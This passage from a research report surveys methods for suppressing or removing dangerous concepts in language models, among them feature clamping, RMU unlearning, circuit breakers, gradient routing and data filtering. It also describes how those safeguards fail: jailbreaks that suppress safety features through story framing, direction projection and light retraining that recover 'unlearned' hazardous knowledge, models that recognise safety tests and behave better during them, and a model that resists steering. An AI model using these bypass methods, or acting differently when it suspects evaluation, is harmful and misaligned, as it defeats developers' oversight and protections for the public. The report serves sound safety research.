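The biology result also calls for caution because the optimiser was given the correct answer and searched for a change that produced that letter. It might have been able to do so even if the clamp had removed the knowledge, so the 90 out of 91 is better evidence that the clamp doesn't control the output than that the knowledge survived. Even so, the experiment undermines the common inference that a bad behaviour needs a feature if it disappears when a developer turns that feature down. The disappearance shows only that the feature contributes to the behaviour.

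### Backups inside the model

A network can also compensate for a block on its own. When researchers remove one component, another that previously had little effect sometimes starts performing its function. They call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by searching for sets of SAE features that would make the model comply with harmful requests when set to zero. The sets worked on about a third of 861 harmful prompts for Gemma and 70 percent for Llama. But many of the features in them, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were already at zero on the prompts where they seemed to matter, so setting them to zero should have changed nothing.

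The researchers therefore removed these silent features from the sets and tried again. Successes fell from roughly 280 prompts to 103 in Gemma, and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the silent features are backups that become active only when the features before them go silent. Some may instead be silent while the model reads a prompt and become active as it writes, but that would not help a defender much either.

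Here the backups protected a behaviour that developers want. If dangerous abilities have backups too, a developer who suppresses only the features that are active on dangerous prompts will miss the backup features, which wouldn't appear in any recording of the unmodified model. The developer would have to suppress the active features, check which new ones have become active, and repeat, with each round adding to the damage.

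This could be consistent with the finding that refusal depends on one direction if the main features and their backups all write to that direction. Projecting it out at every layer would then remove all their contributions to it. In that case, projection at many layers would block a concept more reliably than clamping a list of features, at least for concepts that have such a direction.

### When the input switches the safeguard off

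Ordinary users can cause the third kind of failure because it begins in the prompt. Swain and Dutta (2026) point out in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that a feature can be inactive either because the text is unrelated to it or because other active features suppress it when the text would otherwise activate it.

They used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that describe how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder feature becomes active when the residual stream points far enough along the direction that the feature reads. Other features can write vectors that point the opposite way. The total suppression on feature f is

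γ_f = Σ |w_sf| a_s, summed over the active features s that oppose it

where a_s is the activation of feature s and w_sf is the strength of its negative influence on f. With invented numbers, suppose a request to build a weapon pushes a safety feature to 6, and the feature needs 4 to become active. If the user wraps the request in a story, and features for fiction contribute −3, the safety feature receives only 3 and stays silent. A monitor sees the same zero that it would see for a cake recipe.

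Swain and Dutta tested the idea on five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with about 86,000 prompts. In each model they picked 50 features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, and switched them off one at a time. For 78 to 100 percent of the features, depending on the model, this turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance. Switching off the most important feature did so in 82.5 percent of trials. When an attacking model rewrote refused requests until they succeeded, the suppression on the highest-scoring features rose two- to fourfold and their activation fell by up to 80 percent. Turning up the suppressing features without changing the prompt also made the models comply more often, but turning up random features did not.

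This matches what Assogba and colleagues saw in their top 25 features, even though the two teams used different tools. A no-go zone built to push dangerous features down therefore targets the wrong features for at least some jailbreaks, which succeed without making anything dangerous more active than it was in the refused request. A developer could instead keep the safety features active, so that no story in a prompt can suppress them. That makes the model less useful, as the steering experiments on Phi-3 Mini showed, and the error-term experiments suggest that it would not stop an attacker who has the weights.

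### Suppressing the sense of being in a test

Anthropic has used suppression on its own commercial models to study the concept of being tested, which isn't dangerous in the usual sense. Leading models often recognise safety tests, sometimes without mentioning it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse elsewhere, so evaluators want to know what it does when it treats the situation as real.

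In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an experiment in which researchers identified internal representations connected with tests and with fake or suspicious material, then steered the model away from them during safety evaluations. In some cases, the model misbehaved moderately more often. The most obvious explanation is that it had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Suppressing these representations could also have made the model less careful directly, whatever it believed about tests, because a sense that something is fake or suspicious helps a model recognise a scam or a dishonest request.

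An experiment with a known right answer helps to separate these explanations. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. They also taught it that a certain cue always means a test. With a steering vector added, the model wrote code as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was there. The researchers had computed the vector from the model before this training, so they didn't need to know what the new habit was. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so it is hard to attribute the change to a general loss of caution.

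A developer might plausibly want to block the thought "this might be a test", since it allows a model to behave differently when nobody is watching. Suppressing that thought in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the model behave worse. Suppression is still a useful tool for evaluators, but anyone designing a no-go zone has to consider such side effects, which measurements of fluency or general knowledge would not have revealed.

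### Models that notice the intervention

Some models can sometimes tell when someone has changed their activations, though most steering research assumes they can't. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic computed a direction for a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Models missed injections that were too weak and became incoherent when they were too strong. In the successful trials, the model often reported the injection before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it can't have detected it by rereading its own text.

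Training makes models far more reliable at detecting injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained open models to report injections. The best model detected 95.5 percent of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms on unmodified runs.

Both studies added concepts, whereas a no-go zone would mostly remove them, and a missing concept may be harder for a model to notice than an added one. However, clamping to a negative value and steering towards refusal, the methods that have worked best so far, both add a vector, so a model might well notice them.

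A model that notices an intervention doesn't necessarily resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their trained models were, if anything, easier to steer. McKenzie and colleagues did find some resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). When they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant topic, it sometimes stopped mid-answer, remarked on its mistake and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. The correction was welcome because the steering was keeping the model from helping the user. But suppressing a concept the model needs for a task would look much the same to the model, and nothing in the result suggests that it would resist only when resistance is harmless.

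## Does training a model away from a concept remove it or hide it?

Steering stops working when somebody runs the weights without the steering software. Developers can instead train the block into the weights. The model then needs no probe or extra step at run time, and every copy contains the block, including published or stolen copies.

Training cannot directly delete a concept from a model. It adjusts many weights to reduce a loss. If that loss measures dangerous answers, it can fall because the model no longer has the knowledge, or because the model still has it but no longer produces it when asked.

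### Pushing activations somewhere meaningless

The best-known unlearning method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Li and colleagues introduced it together with the WMDP questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). A developer makes two copies of a model, freezes one and trains the other. The training uses a forget set of texts on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary writing. The developer also draws a random vector u and keeps it fixed. At one chosen layer, training then makes this loss as small as possible:

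loss = ‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is a token of hazardous text and x_r a token of ordinary text, and the loss averages over many of both. h_new is the activation in the copy being trained, and h_old is the activation in the frozen copy. The first term pulls activations on hazardous text towards c·u, a long vector that contains no useful information for the later layers. The second term penalizes changes to activations on ordinary text, with weight α.

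Li and colleagues reported these scores in 2024. Guessing gives about 25 percent on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

They had also held back 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the effect extended to more dangerous material, at least as far as a quiz can measure. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) later objected that RMU disturbs activations without regard to the features in them, which is a problem where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

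RMU's loss doesn't measure whether the model still stores hazardous facts. An easy way for training to reduce the loss is to make the model detect hazardous text and add a large fixed vector to its own activations, as conditional activation steering does with outside software. This requires the model to keep a good detector for the hazardous subject, and nothing in the loss pushes it to lose the facts. Li and colleagues also trained weights in only three of Zephyr's 32 layers, so the other 29 are unchanged and still hold whatever they stored.

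### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues had a different purpose in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They wanted to interrupt a model partway through a harmful answer, whatever prompt had led to it, so their harmful training texts include the answers themselves. Their loss also compares a new copy of the model with the original:

loss = c_s · ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + c_r · ‖h_new − h_old‖ on other text

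The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so pushing the activations past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss any further. The weights c_s and c_r change during training, shifting the emphasis from breaking the harmful activations toward preserving the others.

Unlike RMU's loss, this one doesn't specify where the activation should go. If the original activation is (3, 4), then (4, −3) brings the harmful part of the loss to zero, and so does (40, −30), because a cosine doesn't depend on length. Zou and colleagues noticed that activations often became much longer once a circuit breaker had tripped, although they had not trained for this. A developer can therefore tell from the activations when one has tripped.

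The "other text" included examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Leaving these out improved robustness but damaged the model's abilities. In the first results, circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded under a range of attacks by about 87 percent on Mistral 7B and 90 percent on Llama 3 8B, while scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1 percent.

### The first results did not hold up well

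Zou and colleagues had reported strong resistance even to attacks on the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. An attacker who edits these directly can use vectors that don't correspond to any real word. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to such an attack and succeeded every time. Schwinn cautions that the result may not apply to more realistic attacks. The experiment shows that the model could still produce harmful answers, but not whether a chatbot user, who can only type text, could get them.

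RMU also left hazardous knowledge in the weights. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), recovered most of the hazardous ability of RMU models by projecting certain directions out of their activations. This doesn't change the weights, so the recovered knowledge must have been in them already. Further training on just ten unrelated examples also worked, and those examples could not have taught the models virology.

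Some recoveries required no access to the model's internals. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and an older method called LLMU. Simply rewording the questions, or putting five worked examples before them, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, the starting score in those cases must have been below 10 percent. The questions had four options, so a model that had only lost the knowledge would guess and score about 25 percent. Some of these models must therefore have been failing to give a usable answer.

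In November 2026, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) described a controlled study that found the same pattern in models that had passed standard tests of forgetting. When the researchers changed the questions and prompted strategically, they recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

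### How to tell removal from hiding

A low benchmark score is weak evidence that a concept has been removed, because a method that leaves the weights unchanged can also produce one. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the activations of Zephyr 7B while it runs. The model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. This result is at least as good as RMU's, even though the weights still hold everything the model had learned.

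Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of what removal would mean. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

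I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation really had started in 1949, and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the model's knowledge.

No one can calculate this for a real model, so researchers look for traces of the information in other ways, such as retraining the model briefly and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. Speed alone is hard to interpret, because no agreed number of training steps separates recovering old knowledge from learning it again. If the retraining texts contain the answers, the model may be relearning them from those texts.

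Researchers can also train a probe to read the answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the information is still there, but failure is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because a fact can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations that the probe reads. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on RMU models from which jailbreaks can still recover the information.

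The remaining approach is to find out what the training changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) starts from the weights, without examples of what the model was supposed to forget. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then checks whether a new input produces activations along them. The method detected 91 percent of the content that models had supposedly unlearned. So the training had left a recognisable mark that became active when the forbidden subject came up, which fits hiding better than removal.

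### Retraining on facts that reveal nothing about the rest

Deeb and Roger designed a retraining test that doesn't teach the model the answers it is tested on. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, and have the model unlearn them all. An attacker then retrains the model on most of the facts and tests it on the rest. If the model answers correctly, the knowledge must have still been in the weights after unlearning, because the retraining can't have supplied it.

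The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed, and the birthdays of made-up people. In each experiment, the attacker retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The researchers compared RMU with training on wrong answers and with gradient difference, which trains the model to make the forbidden text less likely and ordinary text more likely. They limited each method to settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent.

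They summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. A model that had forgotten everything would still score above zero on this scale, because some of its guesses would be correct. If the original model scores 75 percent, for example, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 33 percent. Even so, 88 percent is much closer to full recovery than to guessing.

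Stronger unlearning didn't help much, so the methods probably didn't fail just because the researchers had held back to protect the model's other abilities. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, retraining brought back most of the years the model was supposed to forget, which means those facts were still in it.

As a check on the test, a model that had never seen the made-up birthdays went through the same retraining. It reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy, not far above guessing, so the retraining itself taught it little about the birthdays.

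The invented birthdays were the one real exception. After unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, their recovery rate was below 35 percent, about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model these birthdays by fine-tuning before they could make it forget them, and they suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, where further training can easily undo it. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts they have just taught a model, and this result suggests that such tests make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The result may not apply to knowledge of pathogens, which models learn in pretraining.

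As a further check, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew information was hidden rather than removed. They first trained the first half of its layers on birthdays, with the second half frozen. Then they froze the first half and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 percent, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other suppressed ones to 83 percent.

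The test can show that knowledge remains in a model but not that it is gone, which limits its use for certifying a model as safe. If training hid each fact in a different place, revealing some of them might not reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts. The ability to write malware is hard to divide into hundreds of independent pieces, and such skills may matter more for a no-go zone than any list of facts.

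### What unlearning does to the neurons

Retraining shows that knowledge survived, but not how it was hidden. In the second of their November 2026 papers, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of unlearned models with those of the same models before unlearning. They used public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the study's main figures.

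They first tested 23 checkpoints on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. In the usual format, where a model picks a letter from A to D, some checkpoints scored close to 25 percent and seemed to have lost their knowledge of the subject. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the correct answer first on more than half of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

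Some of that agreement could come from tendencies that survive unlearning, such as choosing the most natural-sounding answer. A model of similar size that was never trained on cybersecurity text would be a useful comparison. But the internal evidence also suggests that the facts are still there, and it shows two different ways of lowering the score.

The methods that look most successful on the usual test seem to work by what Shone and Dunlap call a "backdoor"-like mechanism. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text in general, rather than the secret phrase an attacker would choose, and the behaviour is a disruption of the model's own calculations. Nobody planted it deliberately, and the model isn't feigning ignorance. The training rewarded poor performance on cybersecurity, and disrupting the calculations whenever the subject appears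 is a simple way to produce it.

Training with K-FADE or CUT shifts the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent, so a simple change can bring back many of the correct answers. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives CUT as another name for RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, so at least some of these checkpoints may come from RMU. Its loss trains the model to produce a large common shift.

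This result also suggests that the figure of 14 out of 23 may be too low. Before the direction was removed, K-FADE and CUT ranked the right answer first less than half the time, so that test would seem to put them among the nine that had forgotten. If both percentages refer to the same questions, some of those nine still had knowledge that the test missed.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR lower the score near the output instead. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the forbidden text less likely. NPO and SimNPO are more restrained versions of it, and TAR also trains the model to withstand later retraining. In these checkpoints, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the layers, and the last few layers then suppress it. The suppression is rather crude, since a group of neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and in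 TAR up to several hundred times.

The difference probably comes from where each method applies its loss. RMU applies it to activations in the middle of the network, so training disrupts the middle. Gradient ascent applies it only to the output, and the most direct way to change the output is to change the layers next to it. Neither loss requires the model to undo what it learned in pretraining.

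In several of the unlearned models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons, or roughly one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This isn't a practical attack, because anyone who can look up a neuron's earlier state already has the original model and doesn't need the unlearned one. But it is strong evidence that unlearning had hidden the knowledge behind those answers rather than removed it, since a few dozen neurons can control access to knowledge of computer security but are too few to store it.

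In their first paper, Shone and Dunlap made a model get single facts wrong by switching off the neurons that helped it recall them. For 15 of 18 facts, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons. When they targeted the fact of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Losing one fact and giving a plausible wrong answer is closer to what forgetting should look like than breaking down whenever a subject comes up, but it is also dangerous because the wrong answer sounds as confident as the right one.

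On this evidence, much of what researchers call unlearning creates a no-go zone inside the weights, where the model detects a subject and disrupts its own processing of it.

### Concepts that come back

Hidden knowledge can return without anybody trying to recover it. Doshi and Stickland found that training an unlearned model on unrelated data restored almost all of its earlier performance. This is probably because the new training doesn't reinforce the disruption caused by unlearning, so ordinary updates gradually undo it. Companies routinely fine-tune their models to improve their tone or teach them a customer's business. Developers should therefore retest an unlearned model after fine-tuning it, using a test other than the original multiple-choice questions.

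Cutting concepts out directly has not been much more durable. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned the neurons most closely connected with a concept and retrained the models, which quickly regained their performance. The concept reappeared in earlier layers and in neurons that already represented something similar.

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried cutting repeatedly. The model was DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Kapelko used 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements to find SAE features that were more active on falsehoods, and gave each feature a score:

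score = highest activation on false statements / average activation on true statements

In each of ten cycles, he removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, trained the model for five passes on the false statements, and measured the scores again. The scores fell sharply after each removal but always came back, often higher than before. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

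Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is spread throughout the model and entangled with its other abilities, but the experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The retraining used the same material that the ablation was meant to remove, so the model may have learned to produce falsehoods from scratch. Deeb and Roger's held-back facts avoid this problem. The score also measures how active some features are, not how often the model says something false. Most of the rise in perplexity came during the retraining, and five passes over a thousand similar sentences could by themselves damage such a small model. Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment included no comparison with removing random features.

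Kapelko first blocked the same numbered features in every cycle, but perplexity rose to 120 after the first round of retraining because the training had changed the model's representations so much that the old SAE no longer described them. In a later version, the behaviour shifted back onto features he had already counted as removed, which made the scores misleadingly low. A no-go zone that consists of a list of features therefore goes out of date whenever the model is retrained, and the developer has to find the concept again.

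### When hiding may be enough

Defenders of unlearning can reply that it doesn't have to remove dangerous information completely. Deeb and Roger concede that making the information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. If a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain it, project out a direction or reset its neurons, so they can't use most of the recovery methods described above.

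Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, and this training could bring hazardous knowledge back. To address this, Li and colleagues proposed that the company apply unlearning again after the customer's training and before anyone uses the model. A method that only hides knowledge can then work, as long as the company never skips this step.

The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if prompts can't recover the hidden knowledge, and so far they often have. Doshi and Stickland recovered it using only reworded questions and a few examples. RMU resists many automated attacks, but people have written jailbreaks by hand that get past it. Deeb and Roger add that resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure, since one failed attempt is little evidence that the next will fail, and that researchers have tended to overestimate it. Unlearning could still be useful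 as one of several safeguards, because a jailbreak would then have to both get past the filters and recover the knowledge.

This makes the block weakest in models whose weights are public, where it would have been most useful. *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm*, on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that good resistance to fine-tuning is "hopeless" against an attacker with full access and decent resources.

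By the same argument, this weakness is also useful. Because retraining brings hidden knowledge back so easily, researchers can use it to check whether the knowledge is there. If someone found a way to keep knowledge hidden even after retraining, that check would no longer work. A model could seem to have forgotten how to make a pathogen on nearly every prompt, but still explain it to anyone who typed the right password.

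## Can a separate place for dangerous concepts be built in during training?

Unlearning starts after training, when the network has already stored a concept wherever training happened to put it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) attributes unlearning's failures partly to this, since models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone remove one capability cleanly.

A developer could instead decide before training where a dangerous concept will go. If everything about nerve agents ends up along a known direction or in a known set of weights, nobody has to search for it later. Software could monitor that location while the model runs, or the developer could delete the concept before publishing the weights. Sparse Concept Anchoring is designed to control where a concept goes by shaping the activations, and gradient routing by limiting which weights each training text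 can change.

### Reserving an axis for red

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested their method on colours. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input in a narrow middle layer and then approximately reconstructs it. Each input was a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, and the middle layer held four or five numbers. Red stood in for the dangerous concept.

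The network first rescales each middle-layer activation to length 1, so that only its direction matters. Call the result z. Training then makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − y‖² + λ_s · average of (z_i · z_j)^100 + λ_a · (1 − z · v)

The first term compares the original colour x with the rebuilt colour y. The second keeps different colours apart, and averages over all pairs in a batch. Because of the power of 100, it matters only for activations that nearly coincide. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds about 0.37, while one with a cosine of 0.9 adds almost nothing. The third term applies only to examples labelled "red" and pulls them towards v = (1, 0, 0, 0), the axis the researchers chose for red. It reaches zero when z points along v. The weights λ_s and λ_a change during training because Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed values that worked.

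On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label. The labels were deliberately unreliable, so even pure red got one only 8 percent of the time. The scarcity of labels is less remarkable than it sounds, because the samples were repeated draws from just 512 colours. Pure red must have come up nearly 190 times, about 15 of them with a label.

The researchers then tested two ways of removing red: projecting its direction out of the activations, and permanently deleting the weights that write and read the first number. The table shows how much the error rose for each colour. For comparison, the error on red would be 0.25 if the network rebuilt it as mid-grey, and would average 0.33 if the network produced a random colour.

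| Colour | Direction projected out | Weights deleted | Weights deleted, axis reserved for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting the weights also destroyed cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had apparently put it at the other end of the same axis, since nothing in the loss discouraged that. Projection spared cyan because it acted only on activations that pointed towards red. For the last column, the researchers added loss terms that pushed every colour off the axis early in training. They later weakened these terms and let the labels pull red back onto the empty axis.

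These results come from the best of 60 training runs for each design, and deletion was much less consistent across runs than projection. Performance also fell on colours close to red, such as orange, in proportion to their similarity to red. That is reasonable for colours, but a no-go zone for weapons research would reduce performance most on the legitimate research closest to it.

A language model is very different from the four-number autoencoder, which has only about 260 learned numbers and passes all information about a colour through its middle layer. In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, information can bypass a layer through the residual stream, and attention can retrieve a concept again from earlier words. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the researchers' own summary of the work, lists both as open questions. The researchers also don't know how many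 labels an abstract concept would need. Tidy geometry might also help an attacker, because inputs that relied on the deleted axis could leave unusually small activations before the rescaling, which would reveal what is missing.

### Choosing which weights learn

Gradient routing has been through more realistic tests. In ordinary training, the procedure works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on a text. This is the weight's gradient, and the procedure then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing adds a mask m:

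new w = w − η · m · (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is the step size, and the mask m is 1 if the text may change the weight w and 0 if it may not. The model can still use all its weights to predict the text, but the mask limits which weights can store what it learns.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Its version masks gradients as they flow back through the activations, rather than weight by weight. In the paper's largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

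Deleting those neurons severely damaged the model. Its loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had also been important for general text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its virology ability by retraining it on two virology texts. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement barely changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

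Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reduced the damage with a variant called selective gradient masking (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). It sets aside some attention heads and neurons for the dangerous subject and treats each training text according to its label.

| Label | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subject | On | Reserved weights only |
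| Harmless | Off | General weights only |
| None | On | Both |

The second row makes deletion cheaper. The model regularly practises on harmless text without its reserved weights, so it learns to manage without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology, 3.7 percent of the text, as the dangerous subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. After they deleted these, the model predicted biology articles worse than a model that had never seen an article labelled as biology. On general subjects, it did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 to 6 percent less computing power.

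They then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

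By this measure, masking withstood retraining seven times as long as RMU and matched the stricter filter. Part of its advantage over the weaker filter may come from the masked model starting out slightly worse at everything. A filtered model that was equally weak on general text recovered biology at about the same rate as the masked model in the later stages of retraining. These tests measure how well a model predicts encyclopedia articles, not whether it could help someone make a weapon.

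### Texts that nobody labelled

Routing is more attractive when some dangerous texts have no label. If every text were correctly labelled, the developer could leave the dangerous ones out of training and would hardly need routing.

Cloud and colleagues describe an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled texts first builds features for the subject in the reserved weights. Those features then help to predict unlabelled texts on the same subject, which leaves less error to correct, so the general weights are less likely to learn the subject again. In one demonstration, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream, and tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too.

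Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks into the general weights despite this effect. To test removing Spanish, they trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text. The leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

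GRAM, the method behind Anthropic and AE Studio's "off switch", applies the idea to larger models trained from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Biosecurity researchers could use a version with virology while everyone else gets one without it. The separation isn't strict during training, because the general weights still learned from about half of the batches on these subjects.

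The researchers report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through its training. When they removed the labels from half of all training data, GRAM's ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for leaving the texts that still had labels out of training. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

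Larger models also fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. But as Roland and colleagues point out, this measure is relative, and the larger models were still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. The absolute level matters more for a no-go zone, because an attacker cares about what the model can do.

These tests fall short of a real defence in two ways. First, the missing labels were missing at random, whereas a real labeller would probably miss the same kind of text every time, such as text about a new technique that isn't on any list. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies this problem in models of up to 8 billion parameters, using monitors with systematic blind spots and training that routes unwanted behaviour into a removable add-on. Second, Roland and colleagues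 don't know whether later training the model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### Leaving the material out

Data filtering is much simpler, and researchers judge routing against it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their pipeline searched every document for terms from a blocklist and passed those with at least two terms to a small classifier, which decided whether to discard them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training.

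The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of threat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

The losses were in biology. Shilov and colleagues note that when this project's classifier was set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A test of unrelated abilities can't measure what a biologist loses when a model isn't trained on the other 56 percent.

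The filtered models could also still use dangerous material when it was in the prompt, as it would be if they could search the web. Circuit breakers helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar on a leading model whose weights it planned to publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

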